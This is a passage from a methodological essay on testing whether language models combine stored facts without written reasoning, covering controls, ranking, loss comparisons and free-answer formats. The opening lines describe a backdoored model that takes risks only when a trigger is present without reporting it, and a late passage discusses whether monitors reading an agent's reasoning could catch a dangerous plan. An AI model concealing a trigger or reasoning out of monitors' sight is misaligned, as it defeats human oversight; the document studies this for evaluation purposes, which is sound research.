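However, a constant vector can affect different prompts differently. In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, and the model still took risks only when the trigger was present, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the trained kind. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report the trigger. In principle, then, one vector could have different effects for different names. But to produce twenty randomly assigned answers, it would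 have to encode who lives where, which would mean the model had learned the facts.

The locations and functions tasks suggest how a model might store facts like those in FIRST-HOP. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues added their trained vector only at the tokens of the code name. They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of London, for example, that many of its other abilities use, and that training connects the code name to it. Fine-tuning might similarly connect "Grace Miller" to Tokyo and "Ethan Parker" to Paris, with a different vector for each name, and the model could then use what it had already learned about those cities. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that the important weight changes were in early and middle layers, at the tokens of the name. In that case, the steering vector would be how the model makes the first hop, which is compatible with the two-hop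 explanation. Wang and colleagues did not test two-hop facts, so this is a guess.

A general shift can also make a model look worse than it is. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented celebrities, then gave it descriptions and compared the probability of the right name with those of three others. The model always preferred names that had been completions in training, whatever the description, so it scored far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A candidate list should therefore not mix names the model learned to produce with names it did not. SECOND-HOP avoids the problem because all twenty of its candidates were completions in training.

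Prompts about people not in the training set show the shift directly. If fine-tuning produces the same new order of languages for these people as for Grace Miller, the model has not used anything about her.

### Shortcuts in the question and in the documents

A model may answer a question correctly from only part of its wording. Yang and colleagues exclude questions that a model might answer without considering the entity at the start, because some answers are common for that kind of question. When Balesni and colleagues tested models on real-world facts, they asked each question again without the entity or without the first relation, and dropped the cases where the model still answered correctly.

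In FIRST-HOP, the corresponding prompt without the name is "The people in the city speak". This prompt gives the same order of languages for everyone, and the dataset is balanced, so the mean rank is exactly 9.5 and there is nothing to exclude. The check is needed only when a dataset is unbalanced.

These filters cannot show where the model learned the answer. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) points out that filtering questions at test time doesn't control for whether the two facts occurred together in pretraining. If they did, the model may have linked the start of the chain directly to the end, without using the entity in between.

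Balesni and colleagues tested this with invented facts, so they could control what each document contained. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Models that learned the two facts from separate documents could not immediately give the birthplace of Russ's spouse, but Llama 3 8B Instruct did better than chance when one document contained both. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document makes Russ directly predictive of Showing, so the model doesn't have to identify Hay first.

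Balesni and colleagues also tried to fix the failure that occurs when the two facts are in separate documents. One possible cause is that the model stores Russ's marriage in later layers than Hay's birthplace, so it finds Hay too late to look up the city. If this were the only problem and storage were random, the order would be right about half of the time, and accuracy should already be around 50 percent. They still tried forcing the right order by training the marriages into roughly the first 12 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12. This did not help, and neither did an additional loss that pushed the model's internal state towards "Hay" where the question mentions Russ's spouse.

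FIRST-HOP avoids the shared-document shortcut because the fact about Grace Miller appears only in the fine-tuning data, which never mentions languages. Longer, more natural training documents can easily reintroduce the shortcut, for instance if a biography says that Grace Miller lives in Tokyo and is proud of her Japanese. For a dataset with two new facts per question, the control is to train one copy of the model with both facts in the same document and another with them in separate documents. If only the first copy has a low mean rank, the model depends on seeing the facts together.

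### The loss on shuffled answers

Accuracy might miss some of what a model has learned from separate documents, because the right city could have become more probable without becoming the model's top answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, −log P(answer | question). They compared the average loss on the right answers with the average loss after randomly shuffling the answers among the questions. If the model has learned anything about which city belongs to which person, the right answers should have the lower average loss.

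For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the two averages were nearly the same throughout training. This is much stronger evidence of failure than accuracy alone, because it makes partial knowledge unlikely. The mean rank in a ranking test on the same models would very probably have been near chance.

In other experiments, the comparison did reveal knowledge that accuracy missed. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in one document but separated them with facts about ten other people, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss on the right answers stayed below the loss on shuffled ones. It was also well below when one fact was invented and the other was real.

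The same calculation is possible for FIRST-HOP, using the table of 20 people by 20 languages that the tester already has. The 20 right pairs give one average loss and the 380 wrong pairs give the other. Balesni and colleagues call the difference the *loss advantage*:

loss advantage = average loss on wrong pairs − average loss on right pairs

Suppose the model assigns every right language a probability of 0.04 and every wrong one 0.01. The average losses are 3.22 and 4.61, so the advantage is 1.39, which is the natural logarithm of 4. In general, e raised to the power of the advantage is the ratio of the geometric mean probability of the right pairs to that of the wrong pairs. Using all 380 wrong pairs is better than shuffling the answers once, because a shuffle leaves, on average, one of the twenty answers in its original place.

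Like the permutation test, this comparison removes the model's general preferences. "English" may be probable after every prompt, but each language has the same weight in both averages, so the preference cancels out. The loss advantage is more sensitive than the mean rank to a few extreme items. If the model gives one right answer a probability of one in a billion, that item can outweigh many small successes in the loss advantage, whereas its rank can't be worse than 19. Reporting both measures is therefore best.

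### A known fact that the model cannot use as a second step

Even when a model knows both facts and has no shortcut available, it may fail because of one particular kind of fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a small network could recall facts that it could not use in the second hop, and the paper suggests a control for this.

In that study, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 symbols and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95 percent of those facts. The other 5 percent appeared only as single facts. The network first memorized the training questions, and only much later learned to answer new ones built from the same facts. Later still, it began to correctly answer questions whose first fact came from the reserved 5 percent. Longer training never helped when the second fact came from that 5 percent.

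The network could find the bridge entity, but it had no way to look up the reserved facts from its internal state for that entity. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's internal state for the bridge in a two-hop question with the state from a different fact that ends in the same entity. As training went on, the network answered correctly after more of these replacements, which means it had come to represent the entity in much the same way wherever it occurred.

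To fix this, they gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so that the network runs through one set of layers twice. Any fact it can look up on the first pass, it can also look up on the second. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when only the second fact was from the reserved group, and to 84 percent when both were. In natural-language data and with a Llama-style network, the figures were 74 and 62 percent. Sharing the weights adds no new facts, so missing knowledge did not cause the original failure.

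For FIRST-HOP, the tester can check whether the model can use the link from Tokyo to Japanese as a second step by starting from a fact about Tokyo that the model already knows. For example, the tester can give the original model the prompt "The people in the city that contains Senso-ji Temple speak", with the same twenty languages as candidates. If the mean rank over all twenty landmarks is near chance, a poor result for Grace Miller is weak evidence about how the model handles new facts. A good mean rank is less conclusive, because the temple and the language occur together in many texts and the model may get from one to the other without going through Tokyo.

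### Putting the facts in the prompt

The last explanation for a poor mean rank is that the model can't combine such facts under any conditions. To check this, the tester puts the new facts in the original model's prompt and asks the same questions. The model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights, so retrieval can't be the cause of a failure.

Lampinen and colleagues made this comparison using the same information in both conditions. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, and separately put all or a large sample of the documents in the prompt of the model without that fine-tuning. In both conditions, they scored the probability the model gave to each of several answers, without showing it the choices. The wrong answers were hard to rule out because each was true of another entity in the dataset.

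Fine-tuning had failed on the reversal curse, but the model was almost perfect when the documents were in the prompt. It could therefore reverse a fact, but could not do so with facts stored in its weights. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as which of two invented animals is more dangerous.

Another of their datasets, which describes a hierarchy of 110 categories modeled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names, gave a different pattern. For some categories, the documents state only the parent category, and the model has to infer the properties, much as a reader told that dogs are mammals could work out that they are warm-blooded. The model did poorly on these questions after fine-tuning and hardly better with the documents in the prompt, so storage in the weights can't be the main obstacle there.

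A prompt is an imperfect standard of comparison. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model confused documents when prompts were longer. They also used only one model and suspect that nonsense words interfere somewhat with its performance.

### When models fail with the facts in front of them

Small models often fail this control. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises as well as the two needed for the answer. A three-layer transformer trained on such problems also guessed at random for a long time, then abruptly reached 100 percent accuracy.

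In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested what may be the simplest question of this kind on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt has about 100 tokens, and guessing among the three years gives 33.3 percent accuracy.

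Nearly every model scored within five points of guessing. The only exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text. All the models answered at least 99 percent of the questions correctly when the prompt gave the person's birth year directly, so the difficulty was not in finding a stated fact. Changing the wording or replacing birth years with cities made no difference.

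These were base models, not trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Llama 3 8B Instruct did better than chance in Balesni and colleagues' version, which put the two relevant facts in the prompt among facts about ten other sets of people. Detkov and colleagues tested much larger models, which answered every such question correctly.

Allen-Zhu's birth-year question joins two facts that are new to the model, while FIRST-HOP joins one new fact with one from pretraining. This difference may explain why Allen-Zhu's result seems to conflict with the mean rank of 0.00 that OLMo-7b, a base model of similar size, achieved on FIRST-HOP. A model may therefore pass FIRST-HOP and fail a prompt that spells out every premise. The control should leave the known fact for the model to recall, as the main test does.

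The prompt should not make the question too easy either. If it contains only "Grace Miller lives in Tokyo", "Japanese" may rank first simply because Tokyo is the only city mentioned. The prompt should instead contain all twenty facts in random order, followed by "The people in the city Grace Miller is from speak", so that the model has to pick out the right person. Averaging over several random orders prevents the position of a fact from affecting the result.

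If the mean rank is near 0 in the prompt but near 9.5 after fine-tuning, and the model can recall the trained facts, then the model has the skill but doesn't apply it to facts in its weights. This is the clearest failure of out-of-context reasoning. If both ranks are near 9.5, the question is too hard or badly worded for this model, and the fine-tuning result can't be used to judge how it uses stored facts. A model can also do well after fine-tuning and badly in the prompt, perhaps because the other 19 people distract it. Failing this control doesn't count against the model, because it has already drawn the conclusion from its weights.

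The table lists the controls for a dataset of twenty people and twenty candidates, with the ranks to expect if each explanation is true.

| Explanation | Control | Expected mean ranks |
|---|---|---|
| The name or the wording gives the answer away | Rank the candidates before fine-tuning | Already well below 9.5 |
| The name calls up everything linked to the place | Ask two questions with the same kind of answer, such as capital and largest city | About 0.5, with the same order after both questions |
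| The model learned a rule from implications in the training set | Train another copy on the facts alone | Low with the implications, near 9.5 without them |
| Fine-tuning raised the same candidates for everyone | Give each person a different answer, at random | Near 9.5 |
| The model saw both facts in one document | Train another copy with the facts in separate documents | Low together, near 9.5 apart |
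| The model can't use the known fact as a second step | Reach the same fact from a landmark | Near 9.5 for the landmarks and for the people |
| The model can't combine such facts at all | Put all the new facts in the prompt | Near 9.5 in the prompt and after fine-tuning |
| The model has the skill but can't apply it to stored facts | Put all the new facts in the prompt | Near 0 in the prompt, near 9.5 after fine-tuning |

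## Checking ranks against the answers models give

A good rank does not guarantee a good answer, and the answer is what users read. A mean rank of 0.00 on FIRST-HOP shows that "Japanese" is more probable than the other nineteen languages after Grace Miller's prompt. But the ranking compares only those twenty languages, and the model may assign a higher probability to a word that isn't on the list.

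Suppose that fine-tuning raises "Japanese" from a probability of 0.001 and rank 12 to a probability of 0.02 and rank 0. The other nineteen languages share another 0.02, and the word "a", as in "speak a different language", has a probability of 0.30. A program that always picks the most probable token will write "a" every time, so the model still never names the language, even though "Japanese" now has the best possible rank. If the program samples at temperature 1 instead, it writes "Japanese" as the next word about once in fifty tries.

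The tester can spot this without rerunning the model by reporting the right candidate's probability (0.02) and its share of the list's total probability (0.02 out of 0.04, or 50 percent). The share estimates how often the model would say "Japanese" if it had to name one of the twenty languages.

A wrong candidate can also stay ranked just ahead of the right one. While preparing *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified an unnamed city as Istanbul when it was Ankara, even after training on distances to nearby cities in Turkey. A ranking of world cities might well have put Ankara second, far above its rank before fine-tuning, even though the models' free answer was wrong.

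### What each format measures

Ranking measures whether the right answer scores higher than a chosen set of alternatives. The prompt doesn't list the candidates. The model can't write out any reasoning first, because the tester scores each candidate as the text immediately after the prompt.

When the prompt shows the options, the model only has to recognize the answer. It can look up each option and work backwards to the question, or take a hint from the options. With five options, random guessing is right one time in five on average.

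A model giving an immediate free answer can say anything, so lucky guesses are rare when many answers are plausible. This makes a success more convincing than in the other formats, but a failure is less convincing because the model may have refused, used a different name or given the wrong kind of answer.

Showing the options usually makes a question easier, but not always. Lin and colleagues' models, for example, did little better than chance with four options on names that they could produce unaided. If a tester runs all three formats on the same items, the pattern of results helps to explain a failure:

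| Ranked list | Options shown | Free answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model can use the fact and state the conclusion |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Something outside the list is more probable, or the model refuses |
| Near chance | Right | Wrong | The model can check each option but can't get from the question to the answer |
| Right | Near chance | Right | The model can get from the question to the answer but can't check the options |
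| Near chance | Either | Right | The model uses another name for the answer, or it reasoned in writing |

### An unnamed city in several formats

Treutlein and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five cities with code names such as "City 50337". They chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos as the five because models tend to favor famous cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from the coded ones, so the model could not find the answer from a known city nearby.

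The models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average when asked directly which city a code stood for. Treutlein and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1 and divided the number of right answers by the number of valid ones, excluding refusals. A model that refused 90 times and answered correctly in six of the other ten replies would score 60 percent, so anyone using this method should also report the refusal rate.

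For the multiple-choice version, they wrote five options and asked each question in all 120 possible orders, which cancels any preference for a particular letter. They built the list of countries around Belgium, so that France appeared with the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom. Models tend to pick the country in the middle, so even an untrained model could do well if the options were France and its nearest neighbors. The fine-tuned models could still identify the right country and city, even when all the cities offered were in the same country.

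A third kind of question asked for a common food in the coded city, so the models had to work out the country first. They gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

The two formats also needed different baselines. For multiple choice, Treutlein and colleagues used the original model's score. The original model mostly refused to give free answers, so for those they measured how often the fine-tuned model gave the same answer to questions about the other codes. A model that answers "Paris" for every code gets no credit for answering "Paris" about City 50337.

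### The same function as code and in words

Another task from *Connecting the Dots* makes the effect of format easier to measure. GPT-3.5 learned 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down, from single pairs of inputs and outputs. These are the average probabilities that it gave to right answers:

| What the question asks for | Fine-tuned model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
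| The function, written as Python code | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| The right description in words, from a list | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| An input that would give a stated output | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| The result of applying two functions in turn | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The list has a higher baseline because a guess is more likely to succeed. Subtracting the baseline from the score and dividing by 1 minus the baseline corrects for this, putting the baseline at 0 and a perfect score at 1. The free answer then scores 0.41 and the list 0.68, so guessing explains only a small part of the gap. The comparison is still imperfect because the free answer had to be valid Python, while the options were in plain English.

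Models can still do poorly on some tasks when given answer options. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, GPT-3.5 did poorly at picking the right pair from a list, although it beat the baseline.

### A coin whose bias the models got wrong

A task about biased coins gives the clearest case of knowledge that shows in a model's probabilities but not in its answers. Treutlein and colleagues trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5 on the results of single coin flips. The biased coins landed on their favored side 70 percent of the time for half of the copies and 80 percent for the other half. The researchers then asked the models whether 70 or 80 heads was more likely in 100 flips.

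Every copy preferred the answer 80, so their preferred answers were right only when the true figure was 80, which is no better than chance. But the copies trained on the 80 percent coins consistently gave 80 a higher probability than the other copies did. This difference was enough to identify which coins a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases, and in all eight cases for GPT-4.

The models drew on a lot of evidence. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that even an ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to tell the two kinds of coin apart 90 percent of the time, and each training document contained only one flip.

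The models may have answered wrongly partly because they learned the wrong biases. On the training task, they exaggerated the bias, giving about 0.82 for a coin with a bias of 0.7 and about 0.97 for one with a bias of 0.8. For a model that has learned 0.82, "80 heads" is the better answer. Treutlein and colleagues therefore repeated the question with the learned values as the options, but performance did not change.

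A tester who looked only at answers would have concluded that these models had learned nothing from training about the size of the bias. The probabilities alone might have suggested that the models had learned it, even though no model trained on the 70 percent coins would have given it as an answer to a user.

### Yes-or-no questions

A yes-or-no question has only two options, and a model can easily answer it correctly for the wrong reason. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, added new symbols to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and taught the models how the symbols were related, for example that a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new symbols. The models then had to judge statements absent from the training data, such as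 whether a is smaller than c.

In one version, the training data contained only the minimum needed to work out the answers, so every training statement about order was true. Llama was right 97 to 99 percent of the time on chains like a, b, c, but only 1 percent of the time on reversed pairs, where the statement is false, and 9 percent of the time on whether a symbol is smaller than itself. It had learned to accept nearly every statement, so its near-perfect score on chains is not evidence of reasoning, though the chain results alone could not have shown this.

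When the training data contained both true and false statements, Llama averaged 65 percent and Mistral 60 percent across the tests, against a baseline of 49 percent. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the published version of the paper, reports that models mostly did significantly better than chance. A researcher could extract the right answer by testing several phrasings, but the models were not consistent on every query.

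A simple calculation shows how both can be true. If a model is right 65 percent of the time under each phrasing, a user who asks once gets a wrong answer about a third of the time. If the model's errors are also independent, the majority answer over eleven phrasings is right 85 percent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has misplaced a symbol tends to get it wrong in every phrasing. The gain is therefore usually smaller.

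The average also combines very different results for near and distant symbols. With the fuller training data, Llama correctly rejected a reversed pair only 12 percent of the time when the symbols were neighbors, but 97 percent of the time when they were nine places apart. On true chains, its accuracy rose from 61 percent at two steps to 90 percent at nine. A model that joined facts one at a time should do worse on longer chains. Shaki and colleagues found that the model represented the new symbols much as it does ordinary numbers, so it could compare two positions directly, which is easier when they are far apart. In the published version, they conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training. "Nine hops" in this test therefore doesn't mean that the model takes nine steps when it answers.

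Yang and colleagues left out questions with two possible answers because it is hard to rule out guessing on them. Allen-Zhu wrote the birth-year questions about three people because guessing between two would score 50 percent.

Detkov and colleagues' graph puzzles show how much the format matters when the facts stay the same. The researchers put a random network of 50 to 60 points, with an average of three neighbors each, in the prompt and asked about the points exactly one, two or three steps from a starting point. With reasoning off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name one direct neighbor 99 to 100 percent of the time, but could correctly count the neighbors only 43 to 69 percent of the time. At two steps, they named a suitable point 9 to 40 percent of the time and listed all of them at most 12 percent of the time. On average, about eight points are two steps from the starting point,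 so a random guess would be right roughly one time in seven. The lowest scores for naming a point are therefore no better than guessing, even though the question looks open-ended.

### Free answers about facts from pretraining

Most tests of free-form answers use facts the model already knows. These tests need no fine-tuning, so a tester can run them on any commercial model, and the model learned the facts during ordinary training.

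In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested models on two-hop questions whose two facts each model could state separately. GPT-4o got 7.6 percent right when it had to answer immediately, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 8.4 percent. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it got 92.8 percent right. It got almost no questions right immediately but wrong with written reasoning.

The 7.6 percent depends heavily on the mix of questions. Of the 7,232 questions in the dataset, 6,975 have a year as the bridge, and only 166 have a country. GPT-4o scored 5.7 percent on the year questions and 84.5 percent on the country questions, so it would have scored about 45 percent on an even mix of the two.

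Greenblatt's later results show a clear improvement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent on two hops and 34 percent on three, while Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent. If every extra hop succeeded independently at the same rate, Gemini 3 Pro would score 36 percent on three hops and Claude Opus 4 about 10 percent, which is close to their actual scores. GPT-4 scored 9.7 percent on two hops, so it would score only 0.9 percent on three. It actually scored 3.9 percent, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses.

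Detkov and colleagues published newer figures in October 2026, for open models only. Their questions join up to six facts from Wikidata, with 200 chains of each length. From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of questions at two hops, and at most 12 percent at four or more. Accuracy fell faster than the rule of independent steps predicts, since a model with 64 percent at two hops would still get 26 percent at four. One possible reason is that each step uses some of the model's fixed number of layers.

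When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, the same models scored 94 percent or higher on chains of up to three hops. Kimi then fell to 81 percent at four hops, 58 at five and 29 at six, while DeepSeek was at chance by five and Nemotron by six. These models therefore fail on long chains even when they don't have to recall anything, so a failure at six hops is weak evidence about memory. Results at two and three hops are more informative, because nearly all of the difficulty there comes from using stored facts.

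The models did best on long chains when the prompt contained the facts under their real names, answering 36 to 71 percent of questions correctly at six hops. Real names let a model combine the prompt with what it learned in training. They may also let it skip steps, for example by picking the only name in the prompt that fits the period or the country. Detkov and colleagues therefore used invented names in their main comparison.

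### Memorized and guessed answers

A right answer about natural facts may come from memory or guesswork instead of reasoning. Researchers use different filters to exclude such answers, and some are much stricter than others.

| Study | Against memorized answers | Against guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Remove questions whose first entity and answer share a document | Repeat the question with part of it missing |
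| Detkov and colleagues | Remove chains with a direct Wikidata link between entities that are not neighbors in the chain | Remove chains in which one entity's name contains a later one |
| Balesni and colleagues, mixed facts | Invent one of the two facts | Compare the loss on right answers with the loss on random ones |
| *Connecting the Dots* | Give known cities new code names | Measure how common the answer is for other codes |

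The Wikidata filter is convenient, but it can let through questions that a model could answer from a single text. One of Detkov and colleagues' examples asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Wikidata has no direct link between the film and 1946, so the question could pass the filter. But any short biography of Steven Spielberg mentions both, so a document search would rule the question out. Some of the 37 to 64 percent may therefore come from memory of such texts.

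To measure the effect of their precautions, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with almost the same mix of questions but without the filters, and scored it without removing guesses. The success rate was about three times as high. They also used Google, which covers far more text than their own collection, to repeat the search for shared documents. Scores on questions about countries remained high.

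To catch guesses, they removed the specific information from a question. For the Olympics question about Scarlett Johansson, one shortened version asks about the year "the person" was born, and another says only "in the year". If a model answers both the full question and a shortened version correctly, the question does not count. This rule is slightly harsh because guessable questions still count as failures when the model gets the full version wrong. It may also discard a few answers that the model did work out.

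Invented facts avoid most of this work, but fine-tuning may store them in an unusual way. Balesni and colleagues warn that memorized answers can produce spurious successes and artificial experiments can produce spurious failures. Taken alone, their tests with two invented facts would suggest that models can't do two-hop reasoning at all.

FIRST-HOP has one new fact and one natural one, so it has some of the advantages of each. A tester can also use purely natural questions to check whether a poor result comes from the fine-tuning. If a model immediately answers natural two-hop questions about cities and languages but fails on Grace Miller, the new fact is probably the problem.

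### Making sure the model wrote no steps

A freely generated answer is evidence of out-of-context reasoning only if the model wrote nothing useful before it, so researchers usually instruct models not to reason in writing first. Balesni and colleagues told models to answer directly, with no other text before or after the answer, and Evans's example prompt ends with "Answer immediately without thinking."

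Models trained for conversation tend to explain their answers, and instructions are not enough to prevent this, so Yang and colleagues presented the questions to these models as blanks to fill in. They then excluded any correct answer that came in a list of several candidates or followed the bridge entity, as in "1984, United States", because even a short reply can contain all the reasoning the question requires.

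Models that reason before they reply are harder to check, since a provider may hide the reasoning from the user. Detkov and colleagues switched reasoning off for all 15 of their models. With an open-weight model, the tester can read every token and confirm that the setting worked. With a commercial model, several indirect checks are available:

- Compare the number of output tokens on the provider's record with the length of the visible answer. If a one-word reply used 400 tokens, the model reasoned first.
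- Set a limit of a few output tokens, after confirming that hidden tokens count towards it.
- Include some control questions that are practically impossible without working, such as the product of two ten-digit numbers. A model that gets them right is either reasoning out of sight or using a calculator.
- Ask every question again with reasoning allowed. Scores that hardly change are a warning sign, unless the questions are so easy that the model gets nearly all of them right both ways.
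- Look at how accuracy changes with the number of hops. Hidden steps would help most on long chains, so a steep decline suggests that there were none.

The tester should save the settings and token counts with the answers, because a later update by the provider may change what "off" means, and nobody could tell from the answers alone.

Results should note separately when a prompt includes filler, such as the count in Greenblatt's prompts. Answers given after filler still fit the definition of out-of-context reasoning, but a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same filler.

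### Which measure to use

Ranks are best for finding out whether training on a fact changed anything, especially in small models. They show progress long before the right answer comes first, as the coin experiment shows for probabilities in general. The loss on right and wrong answers is similarly sensitive. Accuracy is less sensitive when there are only twenty items. At 50 percent, its standard error is about 11 points, so only a large change can be detected.

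Free-form answers are the better measure of what a user would learn from a model. A developer who has removed dangerous information from the training data needs to know whether the model can still state it, and should sample many times. An answer with a probability of 2 percent will appear at least once in 100 samples about 87 percent of the time, and a user who can check the answers could pick it out. The test should also include multiple-choice questions, since the user may already have narrowed the possibilities to a few.

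The only practical way to compare commercial models is usually to ask them about natural facts and score their immediate, free-form answers, because fine-tuning and full probabilities are often unavailable. The comparison should give separate scores for each type of bridge and each number of hops.

None of these formats directly measures whether a human or a second model could catch a dangerous plan by reading an AI agent's written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing this by giving agents whole tasks while another model monitors what the agents write. They point out that two-hop questions about spouses and birthplaces may be a poor guide, because the facts an agent needs for a harmful plan could already be in its prompt or be much more prominent in its memory than trivia.

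For a test like FIRST-HOP, both kinds of evidence are easy to collect from the same fine-tuned model. The tester ranks the twenty languages, then asks "What language do people speak in the city Grace Miller is from? Reply with the language only", and finally repeats the question, allowing written reasoning. A base model needs an unfinished sentence instead, such as "The main language of the city Grace Miller is from is". If the ranks are good but the immediate answers are not, the twenty wrong replies are worth reading one by one, because "English" every time, "Tokyo" every time and a polite refusal would all give an accuracy of zero but need different fixes.
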